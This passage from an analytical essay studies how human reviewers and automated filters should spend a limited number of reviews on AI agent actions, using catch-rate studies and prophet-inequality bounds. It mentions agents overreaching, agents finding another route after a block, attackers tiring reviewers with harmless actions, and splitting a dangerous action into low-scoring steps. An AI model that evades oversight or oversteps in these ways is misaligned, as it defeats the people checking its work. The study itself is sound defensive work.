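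Yan also tested whether people do better if they decide in advance. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person had explicitly approved 133.

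### Prompts that nobody reads

A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that testers read every prompt and misjudged the dangerous one, or that most approved it without reading it. In the second case, the scarce resource is attention. An action approved unread runs as it would under automatic approval. The user has to choose which prompts to read, which is the same review problem, except that the user can't see an action's value without reading at least part of the prompt.

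Surveys suggest that people ration their attention this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.7% of practitioners say they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% approve by default, while 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some kind of agent action without close review.

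*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, corrupted or leaked files, or could have. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. People post the cases that went wrong, so these figures don't show how often prompts fail.

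Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent and only 31% was easy to undo, so going back to an action later would often be too late. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user can then review the complete session once instead of doing many small reviews while the agent works, which earlier proved much better when an agent's mistakes build on one another. But the file system can't undo an agent having read a password, so the system still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

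### The guarantee for a fallible reviewer

Suppose a reviewer catches a share r of harmful actions, whatever their value and however many reviews came before. Reviewing an action worth v then averts r·v on average, and a rule that would have averted ALG with a perfect reviewer averts r·ALG. For one remaining review, the guarantee becomes

r · E[ALG] ≥ (r/2) · E[OFF],

where OFF is what a perfect reviewer with foresight would avert. With r = 0.136 this is 6.8%. For a quota of 50 reviews, the guarantee falls from 86% to 11.7%. This conversion is an inference from the theorems, which don't model mistakes by the reviewer.

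The staff should keep the same threshold, because the errors shrink all values by the same factor. They still get half of what a prophet with the same fallible reviewer would get. But even a perfect rule for choosing actions could only double the 6.8%, whereas raising r from 13.6% to 45% would more than triple it. A company with weak reviewers therefore has more to gain from better reviews than from a better threshold.

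If the reviewer is better at some kinds of action than others, the value of a review is r_t·v_t, where r_t is the catch rate for action t. Suppose an opaque script has an expected harm of $1,000 and reviewers catch 5% of such scripts, while a readable deletion has an expected harm of $300 and they catch 45%. The deletion should get the review, because reviewing it prevents $135 of expected harm, compared with $50 for the script. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar point about checking AI answers. Under a fixed budget, a moderately risky answer that a reviewer can fix may deserve priority over a riskier one that the reviewer can do little about. The one-half theorem still applies to the values r_t·v_t, as long as the company knows the catch rates and these values are independent.

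Better reviews take longer, however. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the best one, so a reviewer could answer about 221 ordinary prompts in an hour or 108 of the best ones. If every action were equally dangerous, the ordinary prompt would avert more harm, since 221 × 0.45 ≈ 99 and 108 × 0.758 ≈ 82. The best prompt averts more harm if the 113 extra actions are on average less than about two thirds as valuable to review as the first 108, which is likely when a few actions carry most of the risk.

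A low catch rate also makes second opinions worthwhile. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6% and one refusal stops an action, three reviewers catch 1 − 0.864³ = 35.5%. A second review averts r·(1 − r)·v, which is zero for a perfect reviewer. At r = 13.6%, it averts more than a first review of any action whose v is less than 86% as large.

A majority vote would make things worse, because the chance that at least two of the three reviewers catch the action is only 5%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, where students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majorities of seven missed even more. The errors were also correlated, because rarity biased everyone in the same direction. Reviewers who miss the same commands would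 gain much less than the 35.5% suggests, and letting any one of them veto an action also blocks more harmless work.

### When each review weakens the next

If r falls as prompts accumulate, the value of a review depends on how many the staff have already done. The one-half theorem then no longer applies, because it assumes that the staff's choices don't affect the values of later actions. The company can still get a weaker guarantee if it knows a minimum value for r. With 50 reviews and a catch rate that never drops below 5%, the staff are guaranteed to avert at least 86% × 5% = 4.3% of what a perfect reviewer with foresight would avert.

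The staff can also adapt the backward calculation for a quota. Let r(u) be the catch rate after u reviews, and V(τ, u) the expected harm they can still avert with τ actions to come. They should review an action worth v if

v ≥ (V(τ−1, u) − V(τ−1, u+1)) / r(u).

The right-hand side is positive even if the staff have time to review every action, because each review makes them less alert for the next. As an extreme example, suppose a single review cuts the catch rate from 17% to 5%, and the second of two actions is worth $10,000. Skipping the first action averts $1,700 on average. Reviewing both averts 17% of the first action's value plus $500, so the staff should skip the first action if it is worth less than about $7,060.

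Turan simulates this trade-off for a stream of 125 agent actions that one person had labeled by hand. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, sends those above a cutoff to a reviewer and lets the rest run. The reviewer's catch rate after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer's success rate is 100% for the first C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it levels off at 20%.

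| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the guard sends only some actions for review, because the last actions it would add are mostly the least risky. These rarely need stopping, but they tire the reviewer before more dangerous actions arrive. If the reviewer's catch rate were constant, sending more actions could never reduce safety in this model.

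The peak therefore comes from the assumed curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real people. The simulated catch rates are also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, less than the simulated reviewer catches when exhausted.

A rough calculation with the measured rates still shows when a person should see fewer prompts. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, and the user catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. A user who sees all 200 catches the dangerous one with probability

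(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

If a filter shows the user only 50 prompts, the chance that the user catches the dangerous one is 17% times the probability that the filter includes it. The filter helps if that probability is above 47%. A random choice of 50 prompts would include the dangerous one only 25% of the time and would make the user less safe.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer stays fully alert until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

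Rest may not restore all of the lost attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents over seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over that period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

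### Scores that hide which action is harmful

Even a perfect reviewer is limited by the risk scores, and so is the prophet in these theorems, who sees expected harm but not which actions are truly harmful. Suppose one review is left for 100 actions that each have a 1% chance of causing harm of 100, independently of one another, and all have the same score. The staff and the prophet both avert 1 on average. Someone who could see the true harms would avert 100 whenever at least one action is harmful, for an average of

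100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63.

The staff therefore match the prophet, but get only 1.6% of that. *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities* (Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, 2001) proved that every classical prophet inequality for independent values still holds when both the gambler and the prophet see only noisy signals. The values in the review problem are expected harms given such signals, so the usual proof applies as long as the pairs of harm and signal are independent of one another.

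If the company learned that all the risk lay in ten of the 100 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, one review would avert an expected harm of 10 instead of 1. Someone who could see the true harms would still avert only about 65 on average.

The guarantee also fails if the company uses a raw score instead of the expected harm. Suppose a database change has an expected harm of $1,000 and an accurate score, while a faulty scanner has a 1% chance of scoring each of 500 harmless scripts at $5,000. On 99% of days, a harmless script has the highest score. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* proves that choosing the option with the highest noisy estimate can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. A simple threshold policy gets a constant share of what a prophet who knows the true values would get, but only if not too many of the estimates are extremely noisy. The 100 identical scores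 violate that condition because they contain no information about which action is harmful.

A company can correct its scores only by investigating some past actions, including ones it approved. *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* (2026) recovers the full guarantee of one half for rewards with different distributions if the gambler has access to a limited window of past rewards.

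### What people see behind a filter

Many companies now put an automated filter in front of their human reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that lets file reads and edits inside the project run without a check. Other actions go to a fast classifier that leans toward blocking, and a slower classifier re-examines whatever the first one flags.

On real traffic, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Both stages together flagged 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. The miss rates come from just 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped.

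For a company with 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, the first stage would flag about 85 harmless actions, more than the 50 its staff can review. Jarmak warns that when most actions are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers. Both stages together would flag about four harmless actions, so roughly one flagged action in six would be harmful, compared with one action in 1,000 before the filter.

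If people review only what the filter flags, the guarantee has another factor. Suppose the filter misses a share m of harmful actions, whatever their size. With one review, the staff then secure

(1 − m) · r/2

of what a perfect reviewer with foresight would avert on the whole stream. For m = 17%, the filter improves this guarantee if it raises r by more than a fifth, for example by leaving people more time and attention for each prompt.

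In Yan's experiment, a flagged queue didn't visibly improve people's judgment, even though people tend to miss fewer harmful cases when those cases are more common. A model approved eight routine actions and left people ten prompts, including all seven cases of overreach. People refused 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% when they had to review all 18 actions.

Sending flagged actions to a person can also be worse than blocking them automatically. In the Anthropic test, the testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier had only flagged commands for the testers to decide on, they would have stopped 137 of 1,053, or 13%, instead of 89%. Testers might have refused more often had they known that each prompt was a warning. But even if they had refused 45% of the flagged commands, the rate people achieved when half the prompts were malicious, they would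 have stopped only 40% of the total. Automatic blocking is more attractive when a false alarm does little harm, and Anthropic reports that a blocked agent usually finds another way to do its task.

A filter that blocks the obvious dangers makes harmful actions in the remaining stream rarer and harder to spot. The classifier missed 116 commands in the test, and the testers refused six of these, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the classifier and the testers had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A person who checks everything the filter lets through therefore adds little, and for r = 5% the one-review guarantee on that stream is about 2.6%. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who rarely need to intervene in a system also lose the ability to do so.

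In auto mode, most of these missed actions never reach a person. The agent falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, so people mainly see sessions in which the classifier has already blocked the agent repeatedly. Anthropic says the filter doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

A filter can also use two cutoffs. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, accept cases below the lower cutoff, reject those above the upper one and send only the ambiguous cases in between to people. This matches the earlier observation that a review is worth most where the automatic choice might well be wrong. But people may find these cases hard too, so a company should measure r on them instead of assuming that a rate from easier cases carries over.

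*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after further automated filtering. A good rule for choosing those 50 could have a guarantee relative to the transcripts that reach the last stage, but the guarantee would not cover harmful transcripts that an earlier stage had dropped.

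A company can measure how much its own reviewers catch by running a version of the planted-command test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known-bad actions into the approval stream and tracking how many the reviewers stop. It also recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and pausing low-priority agents or adding staff when that load is exceeded. If r is near 13.6%, a test with 100 planted prompts estimates it to within about seven percentage points.

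The test prompts may also make reviewers more alert. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues gave workers feedback on images with known answers. When they raised the share of positives among those images from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer positives among the other images, where the share stayed at 20%. A desk with 50 reviews a day could use two of them for test prompts, which would take 4% of its quota and produce 100 results in ten working weeks.

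## One catastrophic action among routine ones

These ratios measure the harm averted, so staff can leave far more harm behind than a good ratio suggests, even if they recognize every harmful action they review. Suppose the day's actions would do 100 units of harm on average without review, and the prophet averts 99. With a one-half guarantee, the staff avert at least 49.5, so up to 50.5 can remain, compared with 1 for the prophet. Under the 86% guarantee for 50 reviews, up to about 15 can remain. To leave at most 2, twice as much as the prophet, the staff would have to avert 98, and Alaei's bound guarantees that only with at least 9,798 reviews a day.

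A ratio of remaining harm can mislead in the other direction. If 1,000 actions have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, they do 500 units of harm on average, and a prophet with 50 reviews averts an average of less than 49 units. Staff who reviewed nothing would leave only 11% more harm than the prophet.

The shortfall in dollars doesn't have this problem. If the staff avert a certain amount less harm than the prophet, they leave exactly that much more, so the earlier regret bounds apply unchanged to remaining harm.

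### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose one review is left and two actions are still to come. Reviewing the first, a routine change, is worth 1. The second has a 0.001 probability of causing harm of 1,000 and is otherwise harmless. The staff can tell whether it is harmful when it arrives.

As in the earlier example with the nightly release, reviewing the routine change and saving the review each avert an average harm of 1. That is just over half of the prophet's 1.999, so both choices satisfy the one-half guarantee. But staff catch every catastrophe if they always save the review and none if they always review the routine change.

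The remaining harm also averages 1 under both rules. It is 1 every day if the staff save the review, but if they review the routine change, it is 1,000 on one day in 1,000 and zero on all others. Over 250 working days, reviewing the routine change has a 22% chance of letting at least one catastrophe through. The backward calculation maximizes the average, so if reviewing the routine change were worth 1.01, it would choose that rule every time.

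### When the goal is to leave little harm

Minimization prophet inequalities compare costs instead of gains. For example, a traveler sees ticket prices one at a time, must buy exactly one ticket, and competes with a prophet who buys the cheapest. *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) explains that both must make a choice. Otherwise, the traveler could pay nothing by refusing every ticket.

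With two actions and one review, the review problem is the same, because the action that staff leave unreviewed corresponds to the ticket they buy. *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs* (Li and Wu, 2026) describes a hard case from earlier work that has the same form as the example above. One cost is always 1, and the other is 1/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise. The decision-maker's expected cost is 1 under any rule, while the prophet's is ε. For ε = 0.001 the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the catastrophe becomes rarer and larger.

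A guarantee can be impossible even when every action's harm has the same distribution. Suppose the harm of each of two actions exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x above 1. The average harm of one action is then infinite, and so is the average harm that remains under any rule the staff could follow. The prophet leaves the smaller of the two harms, which averages 2. *Prophet Inequalities for Cost Minimization* (2022) explains that a decision-maker forced to choose may end up incurring the average cost of an item, so no guarantee is possible if that average is infinite and the prophet's cost is finite.

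A desk with 1,000 actions and 50 reviews has to leave 950 actions unreviewed, not just one. Azar, Biran and Fiat (2026), in *Multi Choice Min Prophet*, also study a buyer who must take exactly r of n items and pays for all of them. Treating the r items as the n − k unreviewed actions is an inference, but the two problems match exactly if the staff use all their reviews. For every r from 1 to n − 1, they prove that the ratio can be at least

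(3/2)ⁿ / n³,

even for i.i.d. costs. For 1,000 actions, this number has 168 digits.

In the theorem's construction, nearly every action does 1 unit of harm, and a few do one of two enormous amounts of harm. If the staff review an action that does the smaller of these amounts, they may have no review left for one that does the larger, but if they skip it, they leave a harm that the prophet could usually have averted. With 50 reviews for 1,000 actions, the larger amount would have to be a number with more than 48,000 digits, so the theorem doesn't describe any real company's losses.

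Li and Wu therefore assume that every cost lies between 1 and b. For a single choice among n i.i.d. costs, they prove a ratio of at most b^((1−1/n)ⁿ), which is never more than b^(1/e). If the distributions differ, accepting the first cost of at most √b keeps the ratio below 2√b, and no rule can guarantee less than √b/2. Their rules require knowing b, but not the distributions. These bounds are for the worst case over all distributions for a given n. They note that the ratio tends to 1 if a bounded distribution stays fixed while the number of arrivals grows.

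The lower limit of 1 helps a review desk more, because the prophet also has to leave 950 actions and therefore at least 950 of harm. The staff leave the same amount plus their shortfall in harm averted. By Alaei's bound, that shortfall is at most 13.7% of the prophet's total, which is at most 50·b. The ratio of remaining harm is then at most

1 + 0.137 × 50·b/950 ≈ 1 + 0.0072·b.

The last column of the table uses this inference, and the other two use the bounds of Li and Wu. All three assume independent values.

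| Largest harm, if the smallest is 1 | One action left, i.i.d. | One action left, different distributions | 950 of 1,000 left, different distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 12.7 | 63 | 8.2 |

If the most harmful action does 100 times as much harm as the least harmful one, staff therefore leave at most 1.7 times as much harm as the prophet. This bound doesn't hold if most actions are harmless, because the prophet may then leave almost no harm.

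Azar and colleagues also consider a traveler who can buy several refundable tickets and keep the cheapest. If an adversary sets the order of the tickets, the traveler needs on the order of n/ln n purchases on average to keep the ratio below a constant. If the order is random, about ln n purchases are enough. A firm cap on purchases fails even at n − 1, because the price can be enormous on the rare occasions when the cap matters.

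A refundable ticket corresponds to an action that the company has paused, so the staff can still review it. Azar and colleagues extend their method to buyers who need several items. When 950 of 1,000 actions will go unreviewed, the extended method amounts to pausing every action. The staff review nothing until the 951st action arrives, and from then on they review the most dangerous paused action each time another arrives. This finds the 50 worst actions but delays nearly all of the agents' work.

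### Reviewing the worst action of the day

A company could instead maximize the chance of reviewing the day's single worst action. In 1966, Gilbert and Mosteller found that the limit on this chance is 58% for i.i.d. values from a known distribution, and that a fixed threshold gets 51.7%. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* points out that the 58% rule has no guarantee if the assumed distribution is wrong.

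If the distributions differ and the order is arbitrary, the best guarantee for long streams is 1/e, or 36.8%. Esfandiari, HajiAghayi and colleagues (2019), in *Prophets, Secretaries, and Maximizing the Probability of Choosing the Best*, prove this with one threshold, set so that no action exceeds it with probability 1/e. If exactly one action exceeds the threshold, the staff review it, and it is the worst of the day. Let p_j be the chance that action j exceeds the threshold. The probability that exactly one does is

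(1/e) · (p_1/(1 − p_1) + … + p_n/(1 − p_n)).

Each term in the sum is at least −ln(1 − p_j). These lower bounds add up to 1, because the product of all the (1 − p_j) is 1/e, so the whole expression is at least 1/e. In *A sharp lower bound for choosing the maximum of an independent sequence*, Allaart and Islas (2015) found that the exact guarantee for n actions is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). This is 50% for two actions and 36.9% for 200.

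This objective ignores how bad the worst action is. The routine change in the example is the worst action on 999 days out of 1,000, so staff who always review it succeed on 99.9% of days but miss every catastrophe. *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which the rare harm is one million instead of 1,000. The same staff still succeed on 99.9% of days but avert only 0.1% of the harm that the prophet averts.

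The opposite failure occurs if the rare harm is 1,002. Half the expected maximum is then 1.0005, so staff who use that threshold always save their review for the rare action. They catch every catastrophe, but they review the day's worst action on only one day in 1,000. Ezra and colleagues propose instead averaging the share of the prophet's value that staff capture each day. For a single review, the worst-case guarantee for this measure equals the one for picking the worst action. Both measures also give a score of 99.9% to always reviewing the routine change, which misses every catastrophe.

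If actions arrive in random order, catching the day's worst one becomes easy with more reviews. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) calculates the chance that someone who doesn't know the distribution of 10,000 options will include the best one among their choices. The chance is 37% with one choice, 88% with five and 99.9997% with 25.

So few choices are enough because the day's worst action must also be the worst so far when it arrives. Among 1,000 actions in random order, a new worst action appears only

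1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

times on average. A desk with 50 reviews can therefore review every new worst action and usually have more than 40 reviews left for its ordinary threshold. This costs little, and it catches a lone catastrophe almost for certain. It can miss a second catastrophe that is smaller than the first, and it fails if the harm rises steadily through the day, because every action is then the worst so far.

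### Limiting the loss on the worst days

A company can also limit its tail losses, meaning those on the worst few percent of days. Value at risk is the level that losses stay within on, say, 99% of days. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss on the worst 1% of days. As *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) explains, value at risk reflects only how likely a large loss is, while CVaR also reflects its size.

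In the example, a limit on value at risk would favor the rule that leaves the catastrophic action unreviewed. If the staff always review the routine change, no harm remains on 99.9% of days, so the value at risk is zero. But the CVaR is 100, because one tenth of the worst 1% of days bring a loss of 1,000. If the staff save the review, both measures are 1.

The company can make the staff more careful by giving large harms extra weight. If it multiplies every harm of 1,000 or more by ten, saving the review averts a weighted harm of 10 on average, so the staff save it unless the first action's weighted harm is at least 10. The one-half guarantee then holds for the weighted harm, since its proof works for any non-negative independent values. However, the extra caution can increase the average unweighted harm, because the staff may allow a harm of 9 that is sure to happen to avert one that averages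 1.

Existing guarantees for CVaR may not cover the worst days. *Risk-Sensitive Online Selection with Bounded Adaptivity* (Nekouyan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that choose their thresholds at random, and averages over the worst share of those random draws. The paper assumes only that the values lie in a known range.

Under their rule, the staff draw one random number in the morning and use it to set every threshold for the day. Suppose they have ten reviews and values run from $1 to $1,000. The staff could use the first three reviews at a low threshold, the next three at a middle one and the last four at a high one. If the random number falls in the middle of its range, the thresholds are about $1.20, $13 and $206.

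Averaged over all draws, this secures 12.6% of the prophet's value on every stream, the same share as the rising threshold for very short reviews. Staff can't meet this guarantee by ignoring catastrophes, because it must hold even on a day when one occurs. The guarantee is lower if the company counts only the unluckiest draws, but allowing more threshold changes raises it. Nekouyan and colleagues find that an unlucky draw can leave the staff with nothing if they use a single random threshold for the whole day.

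### Reserving reviews and refusing the rest

Under all of these objectives, a catastrophic action can still arrive after the reviews have run out and run unreviewed. A company can prevent this with a hard rule that reserves some reviews for actions above a set harm level and refuses such actions once no review is left. Then no action that scores above that level runs unreviewed, whatever the order of arrival and even if all the agents fail at once. The rule ensures this without assuming independence or known distributions.

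In the two-action example, the staff no longer have to choose which action to let through. They can review the routine change and refuse the catastrophic action.

| Rule | Average harm left | Average on the worst 1% of days | Worst day | Work refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the routine change | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| Save the review | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Review the routine change, refuse anything above 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | one action in 1,000 days |
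| Prophet, without refusals | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | none |

The company loses useful work when it refuses actions, and how much it loses depends on how many reviews it reserves. Suppose it has 50 reviews for a day's 1,000 actions, and each action independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the level, so five do on average. The last column shows the value Alaei's bound guarantees from the remaining reviews, as a share of what a prophet with all 50 would get from the other actions.

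| Reviews reserved | Days with a refusal | Actions refused per day | Guarantee for the other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 0.9 | 77% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.12 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.02 | 68% |

If the dangerous actions resemble the database migration from the first example, each has an expected harm of $2,000 and would do $294 of useful work on average. With ten reserved reviews, refusals lose about $6 of work a day, while letting the same actions run would do about $43 of harm. But if the company sets the level so low that it covers the bug fix, refusing that fix loses $499.50 of work to avert $1 of harm. Refusing some actions, such as an urgent security patch, is itself dangerous.

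On an average day, about five of the ten reserved reviews go unused. The staff can spend them on ordinary actions in the last hour, because refusal still protects against anything dangerous that arrives later. Here the default changes to refusal for the most dangerous cases once the budget is spent, whereas in the model of Pokharel and colleagues it stays the same whatever the stakes.

This also means that a bad forecast of how many dangerous actions will arrive doesn't make the company less safe. Above the level, a review now recovers useful work instead of averting harm, so the company loses only useful work. If a faulty instruction sets off 40 dangerous actions and only the ten reserved reviews are available, the staff review ten and the system refuses the other 30. An attacker who floods the desk with dangerous-looking requests can block other people's work but can't get an unreviewed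 action above the level to run.

The rule still depends on the harm estimates, and an agent may be able to split a dangerous action into steps that each score below the level. Small harms can also add up, and 950 unreviewed actions just below a level of $100 could do almost $95,000 of expected harm in a day. A review also protects less than a refusal, because reviewers can miss the danger. If they catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's test, a harmful action that gets one of the reserved reviews still runs 86% of the time. For catastrophic actions, the company may do better to require several independent reviewers, any one of whom can refuse, or to bar agents from taking them.
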